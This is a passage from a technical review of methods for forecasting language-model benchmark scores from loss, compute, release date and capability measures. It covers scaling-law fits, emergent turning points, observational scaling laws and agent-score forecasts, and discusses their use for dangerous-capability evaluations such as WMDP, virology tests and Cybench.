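A forecaster who fits a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy therefore assumes that the new model will spread probability over the wrong answers as the older models did. This assumption matters less when a model gets most questions right by a wide margin, because it often puts more than half its probability on the correct answer, and then the way the rest is divided can't change the result. This is probably another reason Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score was comparatively easy to forecast.

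Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A company would fit a trend to the probability of every option on every question, extend the trends to the planned compute, renormalize, and count how often the correct answer has the highest probability. It has to do this question by question because the average probability of wrong answers is a poor guide to whether one of them will beat the correct answer on a given question.

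They found, encouragingly, that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows. But among cases where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left it to later work to test whether these trends can be extrapolated, so there is no error figure for forecasts based on them.

### Changes of setup that change the trend

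The wrong answers can't fully explain why scores are hard to forecast, because irregular trends also have unrelated causes. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, and they also examined what happens when a researcher changes the setup.

One such change is the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. Comparing the two groups requires measuring their loss on the same text. When that text was C4, both groups followed the same trend on HellaSwag. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one text and the C4 models with the other. The models and their answers were the same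 throughout. A company that forecasts from loss has to choose which text to measure it on whenever the new model's training data differs from the old models' data.

Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the question is asked. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions in two forms. Accuracy rose steeply with model size when they showed the model the options and asked for an answer. When they instead rewrote each option as a plain statement and checked which one the model gave the highest probability, accuracy rose slowly and leveled off well below the best prompted results. Instruction tuning helped prompting overtake statement ranking at a smaller model size, but it hardly affected the statement ranking itself.

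Bondielli and colleagues conclude that models improve on multiple-choice tests partly because they get better at choosing from a list. If so, a forecast from models without instruction tuning could be too low for the finished model, even if that model has learned no more biology or computer security.

Krajewski and colleagues offered their direct formula to challenge the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable. But they fitted it only to runs that already scored better than guessing and extrapolated over a short distance, so its accuracy doesn't contradict the 39% figure.

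Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulties, and that the two projects they drew on could share unknown biases. A year later, Lourie and colleagues wrote in *Small-Scale Experiments* that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

A score is hardest to forecast when it doesn't change at all in the small models. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

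Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model and a large one with equal loss had about the same score. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues write this as

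score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the turning point, f rises as the loss falls, and a score of 0 means guessing.

They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 scored close to chance on the same four benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models would have seen four flat lines and had no sign that scores would rise or where the rise would start.

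A company that knows the turning point can use the loss law to estimate when its own model will reach it. But Du and colleagues could locate the turning point only because they had trained models that passed it. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other companies' models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

Researchers call abilities that are absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones "emergent", and they disagree about how real the jumps are. Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under smoother measures. Du and colleagues tried two smoother measures on MMLU and C-Eval and found the same turning point. But their probability measure starts at about 25%, which suggests that it counts only the listed options. The raw log-probability of the correct answer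 may start improving earlier.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the turning point

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate the turning point from models that haven't reached it. Fine-tuning weak models on the task makes the score start to rise at a higher loss than it would with ordinary prompting. More fine-tuning examples move the turning point further towards weak models. A forecaster can measure this shift for different amounts of data and work backwards to the turning point with ordinary prompting.

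The method starts with a series of saved versions of one small model from different points in its training. The forecaster fine-tunes each version on several amounts of task data, tests them all, and fits

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the starting score, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the turning point. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

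E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fit. The last step is to set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

For example, suppose models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.10, and models fine-tuned on 500 examples start to improve at 2.00. If α is 1, every fourfold cut in the data lowers the turning point by the same 0.10. Going from 500 examples to the five in a prompt is a hundredfold cut, which equals about 3.3 fourfold cuts. The forecast turning point for ordinary prompting is therefore a loss of about 1.67.

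Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. They then removed the strongest versions of the small model from the fit to see how far ahead the method could predict. It worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

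A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. On the invented loss curve in the first section, lowering the loss from 2.46 to 2.36 takes about three times the compute, which is most of the range over which the method can forecast. The predictions from the full set of small models were well inside the margin, but some of the earlier ones on GSM8K were not, and one failed between two that succeeded.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three sizes, the researchers predicted that the score would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast applies only to a larger model trained on the same data as Llama 2, and that data may have included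 relatively little code.

This method is attractive for dangerous capabilities because it works where small models score nothing. However, it predicts only when a score will rise above the guessing level, not when it will reach a much higher threshold. The most useful fits also often needed a few hundred fine-tuning examples, about as many as some dangerous-capability tests have questions, so a company would have to write a separate training set. And the method forecasts across a fourfold increase in compute, which is far smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, as Snell and colleagues point out.

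### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Patel and colleagues score a model on expert solutions to avoid using a list of answer options. They calculate ten measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. They average each measure in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, which yields 80 candidate signals from a single pass through the text.

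One way to forecast a score is to pick the signal that extrapolates best within the early part of the training run, fit a curve from that signal to accuracy, and extend the curve. A test on one model with 7 billion parameters used its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average root-mean-square error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 from compute.

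| Benchmark | Expert-solution signal | General loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The errors in the table are in percentage points. The new signal was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but its largest error was 6.9 points, compared with about 13 for each of the other two methods. For a company that cares about a single test, a smaller worst-case error may matter more than a better average.

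The evidence is still narrow, because these ten benchmarks are fairly easy and all the forecasts come from one training run. On harder tests in science, mathematics and programming, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the signals across a roughly fourfold increase in compute but didn't forecast the scores. They haven't tried the method on agent tasks. Forecasting a score also requires converting the signal into one, and on a multiple-choice test that step again depends on the wrong answers.

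### Which dangerous-capability tests are affected

The clearest case is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its original version has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so forecasting every option separately, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, would take 16,628 trends.

Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows to produce a weapon. The most useful forecast would therefore be that a planned model will still score near 25%. But flat scores from small models only weakly support that forecast, because scores on the four benchmarks in Du and colleagues' experiments looked just as flat before they rose.

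Companies also use multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that covers laboratory protocols and DNA sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in the laboratory. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't study its format, but it has a similar weakness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that each question has four to ten statements and that the model has to select exactly the right ones. If a question has six statements and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, it gets the question right 53% of the time. A modest error in forecasting the model's accuracy per statement therefore becomes a large error in the forecast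 score.

Frontier models now score in the range where this matters. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model scored about 54% on the virology test without OpenAI's Codex agent software. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

Other biology tests are not multiple-choice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, also sets questions that require written answers, which it grades with a rubric. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists two more tests, ABC-Bench and ABLE, in which a model works as an agent.

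The main cybersecurity tests are long agent tasks. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* lists capture-the-flag exercises, CVE-Bench (a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities), and a cyber range (a simulated network for the model to attack). In the *GPT-5.6* card, OpenAI judged that the models were below its highest risk level partly because, although they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, they couldn't complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves.

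Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover agent tasks, because an agent can take so many different actions at each step that a forecaster can't list the wrong ones and predict their probabilities. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help forecasters less when an agent has to combine many skills.

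## Observational scaling laws: forecasting from models that others have trained

Most outside researchers can't afford to train their own series of small models, as a company can, but they can test models that others have released. But a public family, meaning a set of models trained by one recipe in different sizes, usually has only three to five members. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating within one family usually takes at least five models, and that even then the result depends heavily on the task.

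Pooling several families gives more models, but models trained with different recipes can have very different abilities at the same compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-14B, a Chinese model from 2024, both took between 3 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. BLOOM scored 31% on MMLU, not far above guessing, and Qwen1.5-14B scored 69%, so a single curve of score against compute can't fit both.

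Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of ability calculated from each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. They call the result an observational scaling law because anyone can observe these scores without training a model.

### From eight scores to three

Their main table covers 77 base models (models with pretraining only) from 21 families and eight benchmarks. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval, Winogrande (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), XWinograd (a multilingual version of Winogrande) and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods).

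Much of the information in the eight columns overlaps, since a model that does well on MMLU usually does well on ARC-Challenge too. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress such a table, finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

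The first component alone explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explained about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as its eight benchmark scores. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general ability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Some later forecasts of agent scores use only the first component, and capability indices also summarize a model in one number.

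In symbols,

S = γB

Here B is the list of a model's benchmark scores, γ is the table of PCA weights, and S is the model's *capability vector*, the list of its three component values.

### From compute to capability to a new task

Within a family, each component rises by about the same amount every time the compute is multiplied by ten:

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

C is the training compute. Each family has its own constants θ and ν, where θ measures how much capability the recipe gains from more compute and ν sets the starting level. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.

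The last step goes from capability to the score on a target task, using the same S-shaped curve as the two-step methods:

score ≈ sigmoid(β · S + α)

The forecaster multiplies each of the three capabilities by its weight in β, adds the results and the constant α, and puts the total through the sigmoid. (The full formula has another constant that allows the bottom of the curve to be above zero, but it made no difference in most of the experiments.) The method assumes that β and α depend on the task but are the same for every model family. This assumption is central because it lets a forecaster fit one curve to dozens of unrelated models.

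Since S is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, the calculation reduces to one set of weights per task, which Ruan and colleagues published. The table shows their formula for GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, applied to Llama 2 70B. They left GSM8K scores out of the inputs. Training Llama 2 70B took ten times more compute than the largest run in their fit.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 70B's score | Weight | Product |
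|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The total is about 0.4, and sigmoid(0.4) gives a forecast of about 60%. A second formula, for the same problems without step-by-step reasoning, gives about 17%. The difference is a forecast of how much eliciting step-by-step reasoning adds. When the inputs are strongly correlated, the individual weights are hard to interpret, even if the total is accurate. For example, the negative weight on XWinograd doesn't mean that being good at it makes a model worse at mathematics.

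### How well it worked

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and forecast the scores of the 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level because many models below the original limit already scored almost perfectly.

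The forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute or model size. They often predicted where scores would start to climb, even though the models in the fit scored only slightly above guessing. Having many models helped, because a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump when only five points are plotted. The fit was worse on a task that involved transcribing speech sounds, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

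The test on agents is closer to what a company needs to forecast dangerous capabilities. AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Ruan and colleagues left out the top 10% of models on each, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and fitted the law to the rest. The forecasts for the missing models were close, although they scored more than 10 points above any model in the fit. HumanEval had the largest weight on both collections, so the forecasts depended heavily on programming ability.

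This is encouraging, but the test included very few models. When Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

They also preregistered their formulas in May 2024, and by September they had tested them on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonable and again more accurate than forecasts based on compute, though they described those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning as "a bit off".

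However, they registered only a formula, without predicting any particular model's score. In May 2024 nobody could have used it to predict Llama 3.1 405B's GSM8K score, because the formula needs that model's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks.

### The capability vector is unknown before training

The main objection to using the method as an early warning is that S comes from the new model's own benchmark scores, and these don't exist until the model has been trained. The forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent used its scores of 86% on MMLU and 87% on HumanEval, which a company deciding whether to train GPT-4 would not have had.

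Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to stress that its predictions rest on benchmark scores rather than compute. They also list as a limitation that the laws don't carry over directly to pretraining.

A forecaster can try to get around the problem by predicting S from the planned compute. But this requires θ and ν for the new family, which describe a recipe that nobody has yet used at scale. The forecaster could substitute an older family's values. The next table shows how much this matters by comparing two forecasts from the formula for GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning. The first uses only the model's compute and assumes Llama 2's efficiency. The second uses the model's own benchmark scores.

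| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast from compute | Forecast from its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 44% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 41% | 64% |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6% | 69% |

The forecast from compute is far too high for BLOOM, which is older than Llama 2, and too low for Phi-2 and Qwen1.5-14B, which are newer. Phi-2 is an extreme case, since Microsoft trained it partly on text written by other models, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to produce that text. Qwen1.5-14B is more typical, and its forecast is still 23 points too low.

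A company's next model is always in the same position as the newer families. A forecast that assumes last year's efficiency leaves out a year of algorithmic progress. At the sixfold yearly rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a forecast of 50% on the GSM8K curve should have been about 83%. The AgentBench curve is less steep, so a forecast of 50% there should have been nearly 70%.

The method is more useful once pretraining is finished, because the company can then run cheap, ordinary benchmarks on the model and use the scores to forecast the result of an expensive test, such as a long agent evaluation, before running it. It could do the same with saved versions of the model during training. The forecast requires past results from the expensive test on only a modest number of older models, because Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves from 12 carefully chosen models as from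 all 47. Choosing the models at random worked much worse.

The ordinary scores have to be nearly complete, though, and public records have many gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiled the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found 76.7% of the table empty. It offers a different method for filling the gaps, which may suit such sparse data better, but it recommends observational scaling laws for the harder case of forecasting a model stronger than every model in the table.

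### Learning the new family's efficiency from one small model

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) aim to forecast a larger model's performance without training it. They note that Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope and starting level, which takes several models per family to estimate. Sloth instead assumes that all families gain from scale at the same rate and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into skill, so one small model from a new family is enough to forecast a larger one.

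For each skill k, the formula is

θ_k = α_k + β_k1 log(s) + β_k2 log(t) + β_k3 log(s) log(t)

Here θ_k is the model's level of the skill (this θ isn't the slope in the earlier formula), s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The three β values are the same for every family. Only α_k, the family's efficiency, changes, and it absorbs everything else about the recipe, including data quality and post-training. The skills then give the benchmark score:

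score = g + (1 − g) × sigmoid(λ · θ + b)

The constant g is the score from guessing, λ measures how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and b reflects its difficulty. The most flexible version replaces the sigmoid with a rising curve whose shape is estimated from the data.

Suppose a test depends on one skill, with λ equal to 1, and guessing scores zero. At the old family's efficiency, a planned small model should score 12% and the planned large one 60%. The company trains the small model with its new recipe, and it scores 20%. The sigmoid gives 12% for an input of −1.99 and 20% for an input of −1.39, so the company's algorithmic progress has added 0.60 to the input. Adding the same 0.60 for the large model raises its forecast from 60% to about 73%.

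Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with models from 30 families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2. For each family in turn, they showed the method only the smallest model and forecast the larger ones. Sloth often had a lower average error than the alternatives, which included a version of the PCA method with S predicted from compute. They present the errors as charts and don't quote an average in the text.

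They also forecast Llama 3 70B's HumanEval score without including that model in the fit. They first predicted its skills from its size and data, then converted those skills into a coding score. They describe the accuracy as "decent". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about a ninth as much compute to train as the 70B model, so the compute gap within the family was much smaller than in OpenAI's or Meta's forecasts.

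In another experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues forecast the effect of letting a model try a problem many times. If the predicted chance of solving a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds within 20 attempts 64% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems, the forecasts matched the results for three models they had left out. A company could use the same calculation to include some elicitation in a forecast made before training.

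The assumption of equal slopes is the weak point. With only one small model, a company can't tell whether its new recipe adds the same amount of skill at every size or adds more as the model grows. If it adds more, the forecast will be too low. The small model also needs post-training similar to what the company plans for the large one, since Maia Polo and colleagues had to treat base and instruction-tuned models as separate families. They also warn that their learned curve isn't guaranteed to work on a model very different from those in the data.

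If the company has no model from the new family, it can still estimate its uncertainty. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, treat a family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve fitted to existing families. This gives a range of likely scores for a model nobody has tested, where Sloth gives a single number. But the center of the bell curve doesn't change over time. If each new generation of recipes is better than the last, the true score will tend to fall in the upper part of the range or above it.

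Small models may also score zero on the test in question, which leaves nothing to adjust. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by giving weak models enough hints to solve some of the problems. A forecaster can then fit one formula for how accuracy changes with compute and the amount of help, and set the help to zero to predict the larger model's score. The paper tested this on Marin's series of models with GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, fitting the formula to only the smallest models and checking it on the larger ones. The method seems promising for hacking tasks, where partial hints are easy to write, although attacking a network is very different from solving grade-school mathematics problems.

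### Adding the recipe to the forecast

Another way to handle a new model family is to describe its recipe directly. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected details of 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Besides size and the number of training tokens, they recorded design choices such as the number of layers, and the shares of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data.

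They then trained decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these details. Decision trees sort models into groups by a series of questions, such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters or whether more than 20% of its data is code, and predict a model's score from the scores in its group. The researchers tested the trees on models left out of the fit and compared them with trees that used only size and tokens. The errors below are the average gaps between predicted and actual scores, in percentage points.

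| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens | Recipe details added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five examples in the prompt) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a missing last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Adding the recipe details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%, but size and data still account for most of the predictive power. Programming has one of the largest remaining errors, about 7 points even with the full set of details. Forecasts for cyber tests may also be inaccurate, because those tests depend heavily on code.

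The share of code in the training data was one of the most informative details. More code was associated with better scores on HumanEval but, above roughly 20–25%, with worse scores on ordinary language tasks. Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models to check this, and the results largely agreed. A company that plans to add a lot of code to its data should therefore expect a forecast based on compute alone to underestimate the model's programming scores.

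However, the method has a basic limitation for forecasting a frontier model, because a decision tree can't extrapolate. If the largest model in the data has 110 billion parameters, the tree puts a planned model of a trillion parameters in the same group as that model and predicts about the same score. Liu and colleagues say that they designed the method to interpolate between known models. The test also mixed weak and strong models at random, so the errors in the table are for models inside the known range.

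Some of the details also come from the trained model itself. Many developers don't publish what is in their training data, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 to 10,000 texts that each model wrote without a prompt. A company knows what is in its own training data and could use that in place of some of these estimates. But it would have to get measures of the model's writing style, such as the frequency of question words, from a smaller model trained on the same data.

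### The best score at a given compute

All the methods so far forecast what a typical model of a given kind will score. For dangerous capabilities, it may be more useful to know how high a score anyone could reach with a given amount of pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing results for open models and more than 2,000 that they measured themselves.

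Open models suit this question because many people download the same base model and post-train it in different ways. All the resulting versions have the same pretraining compute but different scores. Zhang and colleagues drew a curve near the top of this spread, which they call a capability boundary:

q(z) = y0 + L × sigmoid(a + bz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y0 is the curve's lowest level, L is the most it can rise above y0, and a and b set its position and steepness. The parameter b must be zero or more, so the curve never falls as compute rises. A forecaster needs only the planned compute to read a score off the curve, so a company could make this forecast before training, unlike one from the original observational law.

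They fitted a curve to the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given compute don't exceed. They used pinball loss, an error measure that penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for each point a model scores above it as for each point a model scores below it. With 100 models at the same compute, minimizing this loss leaves about two of them above the curve.

Zhang and colleagues didn't use the single best score because it can be misleading. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. They didn't investigate why, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked answers as possible causes of such outliers.

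At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions; 70% on BBH; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark; 54% on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To see whether a curve stays valid, they split the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the *coverage error* stayed within 2%, meaning that the share of newer models on or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. If 96% were on or below it, 4% were above, twice as many as intended. The coverage error doesn't measure how far above the curve those models scored.

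The measure is also fairly easy to do well on. Across all six tests, the sigmoid had an average error of 2.2%, while a flat line that ignored compute had an error of only 3.6%. So the stable coverage shows that the upper range of scores didn't shift much from one period to the next, but it is weaker evidence of how precisely compute predicts that range.

A bigger limitation for anyone planning a frontier run is that Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only where the two periods overlapped in compute, "to avoid extrapolation". Each period also lasted only about three months, except for the longer first one. Their main test therefore shows that a curve can hold for the next group of models trained with similar amounts of compute. A company planning its largest run so far needs to know whether the curve holds at higher compute.

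A further check covered about 2,400 open models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and weren't on the original leaderboard. On most tasks, the old curves still lay above the best new scores, including those from new families such as Qwen3. This test covers a longer period than three months, and its results are fairly encouraging.

### The moving boundary in mathematics

Mathematics was the main exception. More new models scored above the old curve than it was meant to allow, and most of the later improvement was in models with a lot of compute. Instruction-following scores also moved, though less.

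In a separate analysis of how far the boundary can shift, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of their data. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Because this analysis holds size fixed, not compute, some of the increase may come from training small models on more data.

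Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it in mathematics, where developers therefore had much more to gain from better post-training. Hacking tasks may be more like mathematics, because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. A biology test that mostly tests factual knowledge may be closer to MMLU-Pro. If so, a boundary from older models would predict the biology result better than the cyber result.

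The results for closed frontier models are similar. Using a smaller set of models whose compute is known or estimated, Zhang and colleagues found that scores on the hardest GPQA questions clearly rose with compute. Scores on the hardest MATH problems and on a mock version of a US mathematics competition showed no such pattern, so pretraining compute didn't explain why the best models did better than the others in mathematics.

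Zhang and colleagues describe their boundary as conservative because models made with unusual recipes could do better than the curve. That caution helps a team that wants to be sure of reaching a target score, but it doesn't protect a company worried about crossing a danger threshold, since the real result may be higher than the forecast. A frontier developer with its own data and post-training methods is the kind of developer that could beat a curve drawn from public models. Zhang and colleagues say that a new recipe would show up as too many models above the line in the next period, but those models would already have been trained by then.

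## A 2025 forecast of agent scores in cyber, software and AI research, checked against results

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well the best agents would do on three tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent writes fixes for 500 real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises from four hacking competitions, and RE-Bench is METR's set of seven tasks in AI research engineering. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization where three of the four researchers worked, published the forecasts on 24 February 2025. The predictions for January 2026 were therefore public more than ten months in advance, which is rare in this field.

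Companies use all three tests to check for dangerous capabilities. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used Cybench to test a broad range of hacking skills. It also used a pass rate above 50% on 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each expected to take an engineer more than an hour, as a checkpoint for autonomous software work. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google compared the model's RE-Bench results with an alert threshold for automated AI research.

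### Six routes to a score

Each route starts from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its pretraining compute. Two of the routes put that number, x, straight into an S-shaped curve:

score = sigmoid(ax + b)

The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, M, and then convert M into a score:

M = cx + d

score = sigmoid(aM + b)

The constants come from fits to existing models. M is either PC-1, the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

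A sigmoid of a linear function is also a sigmoid, so forecasting scores directly from release date or indirectly through a measure such as Elo produces the same kind of curve. The methods differ in the data that determine the curve's position and steepness. In early 2025, few models had a Cybench or RE-Bench score, but many had an Elo rating. A forecaster using Elo can estimate the pace of progress from the ratings, and needs the scarce agent scores only to estimate how ratings relate to benchmark scores.

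The agent forecasts projected the top Elo rating, then converted it to a test score with a sigmoid fitted to older models' results. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the top rating is 1,300 today and rises by 10 points a month, reaching 1,420 in a year. Suppose also that agents pass half of a test at a rating of 1,350 and that each rating point adds 0.014 to the sigmoid's input. Today's best agent should then score sigmoid(−0.70), or 33%, and next year's should score sigmoid(0.98), or 73%. If ratings rise by only 7 points a month, next year's best agent should score 62%.

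### When the calendar beat compute

Before forecasting agent scores, Pimpale and colleagues backtested their methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard with six ordinary benchmarks, the same six that Zhang and colleagues later used for their capability boundary. For frontier models, predicting PC-1 from release date and then benchmark scores from PC-1 gave an RMSE of 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo instead of PC-1 raised the RMSE to 0.095, and predicting Elo from compute instead of release date roughly doubled it to 0.197.

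Release date predicts scores better than pretraining compute because it reflects everything that had improved by then, including algorithms, data, post-training and compute itself. Pretraining compute leaves most of this out, which is why BLOOM and the newer Qwen1.5-14B could score so differently at about the same compute. Chatbot Arena ratings probably make compute an even worse predictor, because they reward the helpful, well-organized answers that a model mostly learns to give in post-training.

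Date was more accurate than compute only when the forecast went through an intermediate measure. On the direct routes, compute had an RMSE of 0.119 and date had 0.125, a difference too small to mean much with 38 models.

Forecasting from the date also has a weakness that a backtest on a period of steady progress won't reveal. It assumes that the industry will keep improving at its past speed. If companies suddenly spend ten times as much on training, a forecast based on compute will rise, but one based on the date will stay the same until stronger models come out and change the trend.

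Pimpale and colleagues chose date through Elo for their agent forecasts, although date through PC-1 had done slightly better in backtests. Release dates and Elo ratings are public for most frontier models, but PC-1 requires scores on the same benchmarks under comparable conditions. The backtests covered only ordinary benchmarks, so their errors were at best a rough guide to how accurate the agent forecasts would be.

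### One model with two scores

An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, returns the results of its actions and controls when the run ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

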